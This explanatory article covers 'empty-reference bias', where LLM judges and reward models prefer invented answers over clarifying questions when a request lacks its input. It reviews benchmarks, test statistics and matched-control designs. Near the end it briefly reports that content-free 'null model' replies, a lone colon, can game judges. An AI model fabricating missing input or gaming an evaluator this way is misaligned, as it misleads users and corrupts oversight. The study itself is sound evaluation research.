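# Empty-reference bias: why LLM judges accept invented answers to requests that cannot be answered

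## What is an LLM judge, and how can a request refer to nothing?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the responses of other language models. Developers use them to rank chatbots, select training data and train new models, mostly because people are too slow and too expensive for the volume of text. Some of the judges' mistakes follow patterns. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) described six of these patterns in *OffsetBias*. One, which they named empty-reference bias, appears when a user's request refers to something that is not there.

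Judges are needed for open-ended requests. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but a request for a travel post about Hawaii has no key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of a response with that of a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these measures work badly on stories and instructional writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried a strong language model in place of the human grader. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, gathered about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of responses, and compared the votes with GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with one another.

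Most judging takes one of two forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a request and two responses, and picks the better one. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues begins with instructions to weigh the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of the responses. The user's question, answer A and answer B follow. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict as A, B or C, where C means a tie. Gu and colleagues also describe a version with two options, where the judge has to pick a winner, and one with four, where "both good" and "both bad" are separate kinds of tie.

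The order of the responses can change a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar responses and then swapped them, it gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases. They addressed this by asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a win only when the same response won both times.

In direct scoring, the judge grades one response at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments than comparing pairs when there are many models to rank, since ten models make 45 pairs. But it is less precise, because a judge that never compares two responses side by side may miss a small difference between them, and the grades can drift if the judge model changes.

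In either form, the tester can also give the judge a reference answer, meaning a correct answer to compare against. (The "reference" in empty-reference bias means something else, as the example below shows.) Reference answers help a good deal in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders. It passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged when given them alone, but the answers it was judging misled it.

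### Reward models, and where the verdicts go

A reward model does a similar job but returns only a number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe. It starts from preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people, automatic checks or other language models have marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model assigns each response a number *r*, and training adjusts the model until the numbers predict the choices. The prediction has this form:

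P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The penalty for each training pair is log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen))), which is close to zero when the chosen response's number is much higher than the rejected one's and grows steadily as it drops below.

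The finished model usually doesn't write an explanation or read a list of criteria. It learned what to reward from the pairs. A tester can still get a pairwise verdict by scoring two responses and picking the one with the higher score, so researchers can run the same tests on reward models and LLM judges.

The verdicts determine how chatbots rank on leaderboards, where a bad verdict misplaces a model. In data filtering, developers keep the examples that a judge or reward model rates well and throw out the rest. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to one question and the reward model picks the one that the user gets. The heaviest use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model scores a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a bad verdict can change how the model behaves.

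LLM judges also help build the tests used to evaluate other judges. For the part of RewardBench 2 on factual errors, Malik and colleagues had two language models check each response independently, and labelled it accurate or inaccurate only if both agreed. They then checked a sample by hand.

### How researchers test a judge

One way to test a judge is to measure how often it agrees with human voters. On many pairs, though, the voters are only expressing taste, so a judge that disagrees with them has not obviously made a mistake. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, note that human annotators of one earlier dataset, AlpacaFarm, agreed with each other just 66% of the time, when random choice would have given 50%.

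The alternative is to use pairs whose better response is known in advance. Zeng and colleagues built a set of 419 such pairs, called LLMBar, in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of them. In 319 of the pairs, the worse response tends to have a superficial advantage, such as a livelier tone or a neater layout. Zeng and colleagues made some of these by taking a request, finding a similar one that asks for something different, and having a weak model answer the first and a stronger source answer the second. The response to the wrong request is therefore more polished.

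With a bare prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs and on 73.1% of the deceptive ones. Judges built on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon scored below 50% on the deceptive pairs, which is worse than guessing, so something made them favour the wrong response. The selection of the pairs partly explains ChatGPT's score, because Zeng and colleagues had removed candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. It doesn't explain the scores of LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon, which weren't used in the selection.

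Later tests are harder. Most RewardBench 2 questions come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25%. In mid-2025, the best reward model listed by Malik and colleagues averaged 84.1%, and the best general-purpose chat model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5%. Park and colleagues made EvalBiasBench to test for the six biases they describe. It has 80 hand-made pairs with known answers, and 13 of the pairs concern empty-reference bias.

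### "Explain like im 5"

Everyday requests often contain words that refer to something else, such as *this text*, *the email below* or *them*. What they refer to is usually provided. One MT-Bench item first asks about economic indicators such as GDP and inflation and about fiscal and monetary policy, then continues, "Now, explain them again like I'm five." The first question makes clear what *them* covers, and without it the second question refers to nothing. The same happens when a user asks for a summary but forgets to paste in the text. Such a request is unanswerable, meaning that nobody can carry it out as written.

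The *OffsetBias* paper comes from NC Research, part of the South Korean games company NCSOFT, and its code repository includes a request with even less content. The request is just "explain like im 5", an internet idiom for an explanation that a small child could follow, with no earlier conversation or attached text. The judge is given two responses to it. Output (a) says that scientists are studying cells that might help to treat prostate cancer, and adds, "They even tried these cells on mice and it worked!" Output (b) cheerfully offers to explain something and asks, "What would you like me to explain?"

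Output (a) makes sense only if the user has supplied something like a news story about a cell therapy. It specifies a disease, a treatment, an animal trial and a positive result, none of which are in the request. This is an invented answer, which means it treats the request as valid and makes up what is missing. Even if the sentences were true of some real study, the response would still fail, because the user did not ask about a study and cannot tell which one it describes.

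Output (b) is a clarifying response. It requires assuming much less than output (a) does, only that the user wants something explained and can say what. The user has to send one more message, but if they wanted to know about black holes, that message gets them an explanation, whereas output (a) gives them nothing they can use.

NC Research's *Model Card for Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B*, the documentation for a judge trained to resist these biases, calls output (b) "clearly the preferred response". Park and colleagues hold more generally that a good response to an incomplete instruction asks for clarification or admits uncertainty.

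The rules in the judge's prompt do not clearly lead to this label. Park and colleagues took the prompt from Zeng and colleagues, who had found that explicit rules raised GPT-4's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. The first rule puts honest and precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and detail. The second bars a response from containing more or less than the instruction asks for. Output (a) breaks the second rule because it adds a subject that nobody named. But output (b) explains nothing, so a judge that applies "executes the instruction" literally could mark it down. The label seems right only if the judge has already detected that the instruction cannot be executed. The prompt contains no step for checking this, and the judge cannot report it because it must reply with "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no tie and no explanation.

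Suppose now that the judge mainly rewards fluency and detail. Output (a) has much that the criteria in the MT-Bench prompt favor. It has a topic, some specifics and a small story with a happy ending. Its vocabulary ("special cells", "a sickness") suits a five-year-old, so it satisfies the only part of the request that is present. Accuracy ought to count against it, but the prompt contains no source text to check it against. Output (b) has no depth or detail, and could be the reply to almost any unfinished request. Length probably matters little here, at 24 words against 17.

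There is some evidence that judges reason this way, but it comes from a different pair of responses, which answer whether exercise is good for mental health. One cites a 2019 study and claims that vigorous exercise can even cure symptoms, while the other gives short, sensible advice. AutoJ and Prometheus 2, two openly available models trained as judges, chose the first. Both praised its specifics and the study it cites, according to the written reasons that Park and colleagues reproduce. However, the exercise question is complete, so the pair illustrates a preference for concrete detail and only hints at how judges treat requests with missing material. NC Research reports that many evaluation models tend to choose output (a) for "explain like im 5", but it doesn't name the models or give their reasons.

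Empty-reference bias is an LLM judge's tendency to prefer an invented answer over a clarifying response when a request refers to something that is not there.

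## What counts as empty-reference bias, and what does not?

Park and colleagues define the bias in terms of incomplete instructions, such as a request for a summary that comes without the text. Weak models often respond by summarising an invented text, and a judge has empty-reference bias if it tends to prefer that summary to a response that asks for the text. The invented material also has to look as if it fits the request, as a summary of a nonexistent article about bees would. A judge that preferred a recipe for lentil soup to "Please paste the text" would be making a different mistake.

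Park and colleagues study only pairwise comparison, but the concept also applies to direct scoring. A judge that gives 9 out of 10 to the imaginary summary and 3 to the request for the text has the same preference.

### Three ways for a request to be unanswerable

The term is also useful more broadly, for any judge's tendency to prefer an invented answer to a response that points out what is wrong with the request. A request can go wrong in three main ways. Its input may be missing, as with the summary. It may name something that does not exist, such as a novel that nobody wrote. Or it may rest on a false premise, like the question "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" (He won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.) *Position*, a paper on evaluating legal chatbots (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), lists "false-premise compliance" among the ways these systems fail.

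Maths problems that leave out a quantity are safer to count under the wide sense. They arguably fit the wording of the narrow definition, since their input is incomplete, but they may read perfectly well with no sign that anything is missing. "Summarise this text", by contrast, contains a phrase that refers to the missing text.

A judge needs different abilities to detect these faults. It can identify a missing article just by reading the request, but it has to start solving a problem to find that a quantity is missing. Detecting a nonexistent novel requires knowledge of books, and even then the judge can't reliably tell whether an obscure one exists. Detecting a false premise requires knowledge of the particular fact. A judge's performance on missing texts therefore poorly predicts its performance on false premises.

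Some questions that a model should decline to answer fall outside even the wide sense. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, covers false premises and two kinds of underspecified question, but also questions with unknown answers and questions that depend on up-to-date information. "Who is the world chess champion today?" is a complete question about a real person, even though a model without current information may get it wrong.

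The direct evidence on empty-reference bias in the narrow sense comes mainly from the 13 pairs in EvalBiasBench, but there is some evidence for the wide sense from mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades of seven LLM judges with those of 48 human experts on proofs written by five models for 272 university-level problems. Several judges were too generous, the worst of them by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also reports high scores for "proofs" of false statements and lost marks for solvers who pointed out the flaw, which is close to empty-reference bias in the wide sense. However, these judges graded single responses against a rubric, and a rubric that calls for a proof may itself give a judge a reason to mark down a response without one.

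Most of the other evidence is about models that answer questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which five open-weight models were given questions with missing referents. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, less accurately than usual but with no more doubt in their wording. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) covers questions that presuppose a claim, with varying strength. Its results are relevant to the wide sense of the term, but they also come from models answering questions.

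A judge can show the bias without hallucinating anything. Its whole output may be "Output (a)", which makes no claim about cancer cells or anything else. The answering model invented the content, and the judge's mistake was to reward it. The same language model could in principle ask a sensible question when a user sends it "explain like im 5", and still prefer the invented answer when it compares two responses. We therefore can't infer how often judges reward guesses from how often models guess.

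The studies of answering models use LLM judges only to label responses. In *AbstentionBench*, a judge decides whether a response abstained. One candidate judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time but caught only 75% of the abstentions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, the judge decides whether a response agrees with a claim, disagrees or stays neutral. It scored 0.93 against human labels on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Judges can evidently recognise most pushback when asked to look for it, but these results don't show whether they would prefer it to a fluent invention.

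### Hard cases

Park and colleagues kept a pair of responses in their test only when they all agreed that the right one could be objectively told from the wrong one. Real requests are often less clear, and a judge should sometimes prefer the response that supplies the missing content.

Suppose a user attaches a sales report and asks for a summary. The answering model reads the file, but the judge's transcript contains only the typed words. One response summarises the report and the other says there is no attachment. The summary deserves the higher score if it is faithful to the file. But the judge would see the same transcript if the user had forgotten to attach the file, so the tester can't infer bias from either verdict. Whether a reference is empty depends on what the answering model received, and the tester has to give the judge that information. The transcript would also look the same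 if the file had arrived but the model could only handle text. In that case the model should say that it can't read the file, which the grading rules in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) treat as an appropriate abstention.

Problems with a missing quantity allow more kinds of response. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such problems by mapping the solution steps of a complete problem, removing or altering a condition that the solution needs, and rewriting the problem so that it seemed complete. To train models on these problems, they sorted responses into five types and gave each type a reward. Here is their scale applied to a simple example: "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels at constant speed to a town 180 km away. When does it arrive?"

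| What the response does | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing quantity | "How fast is the train going?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a formula | "180/*v* hours after 9:00, where *v* is the speed in km/h." | 0.6 |
| Declines to give an answer | "The problem doesn't contain enough information." | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 90 km/h, at 11:00." | −0.3 |
| Silently makes up the quantity | "At 11:00." | −1.0 |

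The silent answer deserves the lowest score because a reader can't tell that the 11:00 depends on a speed the model chose. The order of the top scores is more debatable. Tong and colleagues say that their scores encode a preference hierarchy, so the scores don't measure what users find useful. Each response must also fall into exactly one type, and there is no separate type for a response that gives the formula and then asks for the speed, which would probably help the user most. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly saying what is missing. On that scale, "I can't say, because you haven't given the speed" can earn full marks, but Tong and colleagues would give it 0.3. Neither scale rewards the silent 11:00, and a judge that ranks it above any response that points out the missing speed is showing empty-reference bias.

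Suppose a manager asks how to use the "Halvorsen retention ladder", a name invented for this example, to stop customers cancelling. One response describes the ladder's five rungs. The other says it doesn't recognise the name, asks where the manager found it, and offers some ordinary advice about cancellations. The second response should win whether or not the framework exists, so the judge doesn't need to know. Even if the ladder comes from the company's own training manual, the five rungs are made up, because the model has never seen the manual. And because the ladder might be real, the second response should say "I don't know this framework" rather than claim that there is no such thing. If a model had looked the framework up and found a real description, its answer wouldn't be an invention.

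Vague requests are different. "Write a birthday message for my sister" leaves out her name, her age and what she is like, but a warm, general message will suit most people who ask, and they can easily add the name. It deserves a higher score than a reply with four questions. A guess is reasonable when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong guess would do, is smaller than the inconvenience of one more message. The birthday message passes that test, but the story about cancer cells fails it because a user might want any of thousands of things explained. A legal deadline may fail it even when the guess is probably right, because somebody could lose their case if it is wrong. Under the rules in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a single answer to an underspecified request, with no caveat and no challenge, is not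 an abstention. The birthday message fits that description, but it would be wrong to mark it down for that.

In creative work the user may want invention. If somebody asks for a newspaper review of an imaginary novel, a judge should prefer a made-up review to a response that asks for a copy of the novel. But if a novelist writes "Summarise chapter three of my book" and forgets to paste it in, a made-up summary is no use, even though the book is fiction. The difference is whether the user believes the work exists and expects the response to be true to it.

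The last case is a response that admits the gap and then guesses anyway: "You haven't attached the article. If you mean this morning's story about the rail strike, here is a short summary." This should beat the same summary without the warning, since the user can see what to discard. Whether it should beat a plain request for the article depends on the guess. A short summary of a likely candidate may save the user a message, but four paragraphs about an imagined article waste the user's time, even with a warning. The published scales disagree here too. Tong and colleagues rank a stated assumption below a plain refusal, whereas the rules in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* treat an explicit expression of uncertainty as the mark of an abstention. There is also wider disagreement about how much credit partial pushback should get. Such responses are best left out of the pairs used to test for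 the bias.

The most cautious response doesn't always deserve to win, either. Taranukhin and Shwartz discuss a user who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A 30-day rule exists, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A good response corrects the number and cites the right rule. Refusing to discuss legal deadlines at all avoids false statements but withholds information the user needs. Taranukhin and Shwartz think a response can properly combine several acts, such as answering part of a question, asking for a missing fact and warning about the rest. A clarifying response therefore has to deal with the actual fault in the request, and declining to answer isn't enough for it to win.

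### Other biases that look similar

An invented answer is often longer than a clarifying response, so a judge with length bias, meaning a preference for longer responses whatever their quality, will tend to pick it. Park and colleagues tried to separate length bias from empty-reference bias. They measured one of their judges on another test and found that length began to matter when the wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one. They then edited the pairs for the five biases other than length bias so that neither response was more than twice as long as the other. This makes length an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, though it could still have some influence.

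Concreteness bias is harder to separate from empty-reference bias. It is the tendency to trust a response more because it contains specific details such as numbers, technical terms or citations, and invented answers are usually full of them. But empty-reference bias can occur only when the request refers to something that is missing, while a judge with concreteness bias can also go wrong on a complete question, as AutoJ and Prometheus 2 did with the one about exercise. One could test for empty-reference bias by taking the details out of the invented answer, leaving only "Scientists have found something that might help sick people." If a judge still preferred this to "What would you like me to explain?", the details could not be the whole reason.

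*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) catalogues 12 biases in LLM judges, but not empty-reference bias. This may be because its method changes either the responses or the judge's instructions and checks whether the verdict changes. To test for authority bias, for example, a language model invents a book citation and adds it to an answer, leaving the user's question unchanged. The citation should make no difference to an unbiased judge. A test for empty-reference bias has to change the question, because the gap is in the question.

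The scores on EvalBiasBench also suggest that length bias and empty-reference bias are separate weaknesses. On the length pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly in 31 of 34 judgments and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in only 8. On the empty-reference pairs, GPT-4o was right in 13 of 26 judgments and the smaller model in 16. That gap is too small to show that the smaller model is better on these pairs, but GPT-4o's large advantage on length clearly didn't carry over to them.

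Nested instruction bias can arise when the text the user supplies contains a question or request. For example, if the user writes "Translate this into French: What is the capital of Peru?", a judge with this bias prefers "Lima", which answers the question, to a correct translation. Park and colleagues describe a related mistake, content continuation bias, in which the judge prefers a response that continues the user's text as if it were a story. In both cases the input is present, but the judge prefers a response that doesn't do what the user asked with it.

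Sycophancy overlaps with the wide sense of empty-reference bias but hardly at all with the narrow one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines sycophancy in judges as a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user, whether or not they are true. Somebody who types "explain like im 5" has expressed no opinion, so there is nothing to agree with. Somebody who asks why Einstein won the prize for relativity has a mistaken belief, and a judge that rewards a response for going along with it could be showing either bias. One way to tell would be to vary how certain the user sounds. If the judge's preference for the compliant answer grows with the user's certainty, sycophancy is the more likely explanation.

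Finally, some judges accept responses with no content. A "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every request can win a large share of comparisons under several judging methods, and a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" can be enough to get a favourable verdict. This isn't empty-reference bias, because it also happens with complete requests and doesn't involve making up an input. But it could hide empty-reference bias, since a judge that favours empty replies might choose "What would you like me to explain?" only because it has little content. To rule this out, a tester can attach the same reply to a complete request, such as "Explain black holes like I'm five", where it should lose.

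## How is the bias tested?

Park and colleagues found empty-reference bias by examining judges' mistakes. They ran six judges (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, AutoJ and Prometheus 2) on existing tests such as LLMBar. When a judge chose the worse response, the researchers guessed which feature of that response had misled it. They then tested the guess on more pairs with the same feature, some taken from existing test sets and some they wrote themselves. They accepted the guess as a bias if the judges consistently did worse on these pairs, and dropped it if most judges did well on them.

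Park and colleagues tested and rejected some plausible hypotheses, including that judges favour a friendly tone. An error on a request to sort four fruits alphabetically had suggested this. The judge preferred a response that opened with "Sure! Here's the sorted list:" and then gave the wrong order, over one that gave only the correct list. Park and colleagues also rejected the hypotheses that judges prefer bullet points and that they prefer responses that repeat words from the request. Since plausible hypotheses can fail this procedure, the fact that empty-reference bias passed it carries some weight.

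To build EvalBiasBench, Park and colleagues started with the pairs that had confirmed the biases. They filtered, edited or replaced them until all five authors agreed on the label and thought the wrong response displayed the intended bias. They also applied the two-to-one length limit in every category except length.

Some of the reused pairs are probably in the test because Llama 3, AutoJ or Prometheus 2 got them wrong. Park and colleagues later scored those same judges on the test, so those judges' scores may be too low, as ChatGPT's were on LLMBar. GPT-4o, Phi-3, Mixtral and the reward models were not used to find the pairs, so their scores are more reliable evidence.

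### What 26 judgments can show

The judge sees each of the 13 empty-reference pairs twice, once in each order, which makes 26 judgments. A judge with no tendency either way would do about as well as a coin. The probability that a coin gets exactly *k* of them right is

C(26, *k*) / 2²⁶

where C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judgments out of 26. Adding up these probabilities, a coin gets 7 or fewer right 1.4% of the time and 19 or more right equally often, 2.9% in total. Widening the range to 8 or fewer and 18 or more raises the total to 7.6%, which is above the usual 5% limit. So any score from 8 to 18, or 31% to 69%, is compatible with guessing.

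Park and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix and treat a score significantly below chance as a sign of bias. A score near 50% doesn't show a preference for invented answers, but a judge that picks the made-up summary half the time is still not much use on such requests.

The test can also easily miss a real bias. If a judge truly preferred the invented answer 70% of the time, and all 26 judgments were independent, it would score 7 or fewer only 46% of the time. A tester would need roughly 50 independent pairs to detect that bias 80% of the time, and closer to 200 if the judge preferred the invented answer 60% of the time.

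However, the 26 judgments are usually not independent. If the order of the responses makes no difference to a judge, its second verdict on each pair repeats the first, and there are only 13 independent results. The thresholds then become 2 or fewer and 11 or more correct pairs. These thresholds always apply to reward models, because they score each response separately. Their correct judgments therefore come in twos, and every reward model in the published results has an even number of them on these pairs.

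An LLM judge's two verdicts on a pair, one for each order, are partly correlated. On three other tests, the judges in the study gave the same verdict in both orders 64% to 89% of the time on average. If ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts, 26 judgments carry about as much information as 26/(1 + ρ) independent ones. For a judge that is right half the time, those agreement rates give a ρ of about 0.3 and 0.8, so the 26 judgments would carry as much information as about 20 and 15 independent ones. Running the test again wouldn't add information, because Park and colleagues had each judge give its most probable output, which is the same on every run.

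The total also doesn't show how a judge reached it. A judge that always chooses the first response will score exactly 13 out of 26, whatever the responses say. So will a judge that is right in both orders on six pairs, wrong in both on six, and right in only one order on the last. Reporting the verdicts for each pair would distinguish these two cases.

Allowing a tie changes the chance level. Park and colleagues' prompt doesn't allow ties, so a guess is right half the time. A judge that guesses A, B or "tie" equally often, and gets no credit for a tie, will be right a third of the time, or in about 9 of 26 judgments.

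| Assumption | Expected from guessing | Worse than chance | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, 26 independent judgments | 13 of 26 | 7 or fewer | 19 or more |
| No ties, both orders always agree | 6.5 of 13 | 2 or fewer | 11 or more |
| Ties allowed and counted as wrong, 26 independent judgments | 8.7 of 26 | 3 or fewer | 14 or more |

A score of 15 out of 26 would therefore be significantly better than chance if ties were allowed, but not under a forced choice. The tester could instead give half a point for a tie, which keeps the expected score at 13, or leave ties out, which keeps chance at 50% but shrinks an already small sample. None of these methods is fully satisfactory, because a guessing judge won't necessarily call a tie exactly a third of the time. A tie on these pairs isn't neutral either, because it rates a made-up summary as equal to an honest request for the text.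 It is best to report ties separately.

A judge may also refuse to choose. Given "Summarise this text" and no text, it might sensibly reply that there is nothing to summarise, without giving a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects judges, found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none of them. It warns against treating such replies as formatting errors and recommends reporting worst-case bounds. For example, if a judge is right 12 times, wrong 10 times and gives no verdict 4 times, its score lies between 12 and 16 out of 26.

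### The missing control

Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits of EvalBiasBench. They selected or wrote the examples by hand, so the variety may be small, and they recommend it only as a supporting test. Real models may not produce the deceptive responses that people wrote for it. The test also does not cover direct scoring.

A more serious limit is that the clarifying response is always the right one. *JudgeSense* advises testers to calculate the score of a rule with no understanding before they report models' scores. Its own test needed that check because, at one stage, the choice of prompt wording alternated in step with the right answers and gave them away. The rule "choose the response that asks for something" could score close to 100% on the 13 empty-reference pairs. A judge that followed this rule would look free of the bias, but it would also choose a needless question over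 a good summary every time.

The tester has the judge compare the same two responses with and without the missing input. For example, the tester can add a news story about a cell therapy for prostate cancer that had worked in mice to the request "explain like im 5". Output (a), the little story about scientists and special cells, is then a fair explanation of the text, and "What would you like me to explain?" is a pointless question. When the tester removes the news story, the question becomes the better response.

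| Preferred without the story | Preferred with the story | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying response | Explanation | The verdict depends on whether the story is there |
| Explanation | Explanation | The judge accepts the explanation with or without a source |
| Clarifying response | Clarifying response | The judge favours questions, or dislikes this explanation |
| Explanation | Clarifying response | The judge is wrong both times |

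A judge that always prefers the response asking for more information scores 50% on this design, as does a judge that always prefers the fuller answer. If the tester also repeats each comparison with the order of the responses swapped, each pair produces four judgments. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16, and a judge that always picks the first response never does.

A tester can make the pairs fairly easily by taking a complete request and a real model's good answer, then deleting the input from the request. This means fewer responses have to be made by hand, but a faithful summary may be more specific than the answers weak models invent. To cover those invented answers, the tester can collect real ones and write a source text to fit each.

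McNemar's test, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses for a similar before-and-after comparison, suits the results. Let *b* be the number of pairs on which the judge picks the explanation only when the story is present, and *c* the number on which it picks the explanation only when the story is absent. The statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at 5%. With 100 pairs, *b* = 30 and *c* = 10, it is 9.0, so the judge is clearly sensitive to the story. The tester should also report the other 60 pairs, on which the judge's preference stayed the same and was therefore wrong once per pair.

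The result in the second row of the table could have two causes. A judge may accept the explanation both times because it fails to detect that the story is missing, or because it favours concrete detail and pays little attention to sources in general. Attaching an unrelated story, such as an article about a rail strike, is one way to find out which. This works better with direct scoring than with pairs, since neither response is good in that case, but the grade for the explanation should certainly fall.

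In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran a similar test on judges that grade answers to questions about images. The judge graded a response from 1 to 10 with the original question and image, then graded it again after the researchers had removed or replaced the question or the image. They divided the drop in the grade by the largest drop possible, so a drop from 9 to 1 counts as 1 and a drop from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25. A rise counts as zero.

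Three judges detected a wrong question far more reliably than a missing one. GPT-5.1's grades fell by the full 1.0 when an unrelated question replaced the original, but by only 0.21 when the question was blank. The corresponding drops were 0.99 and 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, and 0.98 and 0.28 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, a blank question is an imperfect substitute for an empty reference, because a user who sends only a picture may well want it described.

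A black image is a closer match, since a question such as "What is this?" then refers to nothing visible. Gemini 3 Pro's grades fell by 0.91 with black images, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 0.19. At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that had earned a 10 would still get about 8 with nothing to support it. The experiment gave judges no clarifying response to choose instead, so it measures how far they tolerate unsupported answers, not which response they would prefer.

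Researchers already use controls when testing the models that answer requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) mixes impossible coding requests with solvable ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The controls also exposed weaknesses in the grading. The study's LLM judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses. Most of the disagreements were on solvable requests where the answering model had used a real software package but invented one of its functions.

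### Do other bias tests cover it?

Three broader efforts to find biases in judges either omit empty-reference bias or would have difficulty detecting it. CALM, Ye and colleagues' method in *Justice or Prejudice?*, keeps the user's question fixed and counts an unchanged verdict as a success. Adding a version with the input deleted wouldn't fix this, because deleting the input changes the right verdict. If a judge preferred a summary both with and without the text to be summarized, CALM would count it as a success.

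JudgeBiasBench, the test in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, also lists 12 types: length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness, superficial reflection (favouring a response that seems to follow second thoughts), bandwagon, position, gender and race. For the style types, a language model rewrites both responses so that the worse one has the feature that triggers the bias and the better one lacks it. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. The method can't include a change that reverses the correct verdict, because the better response has to stay better.

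The omission may also reflect a stricter definition of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses the word only for cases where something irrelevant to quality sways the verdict. If a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality, the paper calls that a judgment error. It reclassifies familiar knowledge bias, another of the six types in EvalBiasBench, as a judgment error, but doesn't classify empty-reference bias. Under these definitions, a judge seems to be making an error if it never noticed that the text was missing, and is more plausibly biased if it could report the gap when asked but still preferred the fluent summary. EvalBiasBench can't distinguish these cases because it records only the judge's choice.

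*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a "teacher" model to find biases in a judge. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each pair to add a known bias. The judge then picks a response and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. To check each candidate bias, the teacher adds it to the worse responses in a second test, JudgeBench. The candidate counts as a bias if the judge's error rate rises. This method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge, including a preference for novelty.

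This search could in principle identify empty-reference bias as a candidate if the first set of pairs happened to contain a request with missing input. The confirmation step would still be a problem, because JudgeBench consists of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the method changes neither the question nor the better response. The teacher can make a wrong answer to a complete maths problem longer, more novel or more confident, but rewriting that answer cannot make "Please send me the problem" the right reply.

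### Questions that the documents cannot answer

The closest large tests of judges come from retrieval systems, where a model answers a question using documents from a search. Sometimes the documents don't contain the answer, and the model should say so. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) includes such questions, drawn from three existing collections, to test whether reward models can recognise when a model should decline to answer.

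*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test for judges, ContextualJudgeBench, with 2,000 pairs of responses. It covers refusal, faithfulness to the documents, completeness and conciseness. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better response whichever order the two are shown in, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 18 judges, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%. That score covers the whole test, so it doesn't show how well judges handle refusals.

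*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) comes closer to having a control. In 957 of its 1,220 pairs of legal responses, the first important difference is whether refusing was appropriate. The paper separates these pairs into those with answerable questions (610) and those with unanswerable ones (347), so a reward model that always favours refusal will fail on the larger group. But the two groups contain different questions and responses, so a reward model could still do well by picking up on differences in wording or subject.

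In all three tests, the judge has documents to read, but the documents don't settle the question. An answer they don't support is in one respect easier to check than an answer about a missing attachment, because the judge can compare each claim with the text. Another recent test, *PhantomBench* (2026), asks about things that don't exist, but it tests the models that answer rather than the judge. Its LLM judge only decides whether a response abstained, as in *AbstentionBench*.

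The retrieval tests could supply material for the matched design. Their pairs already include documents and, in many cases, an answer that the documents support. A tester could have the judge compare each supported answer with a response that asks for the documents, once with the documents attached and once without them.

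## How often do judges fail, and do stronger ones fail less?

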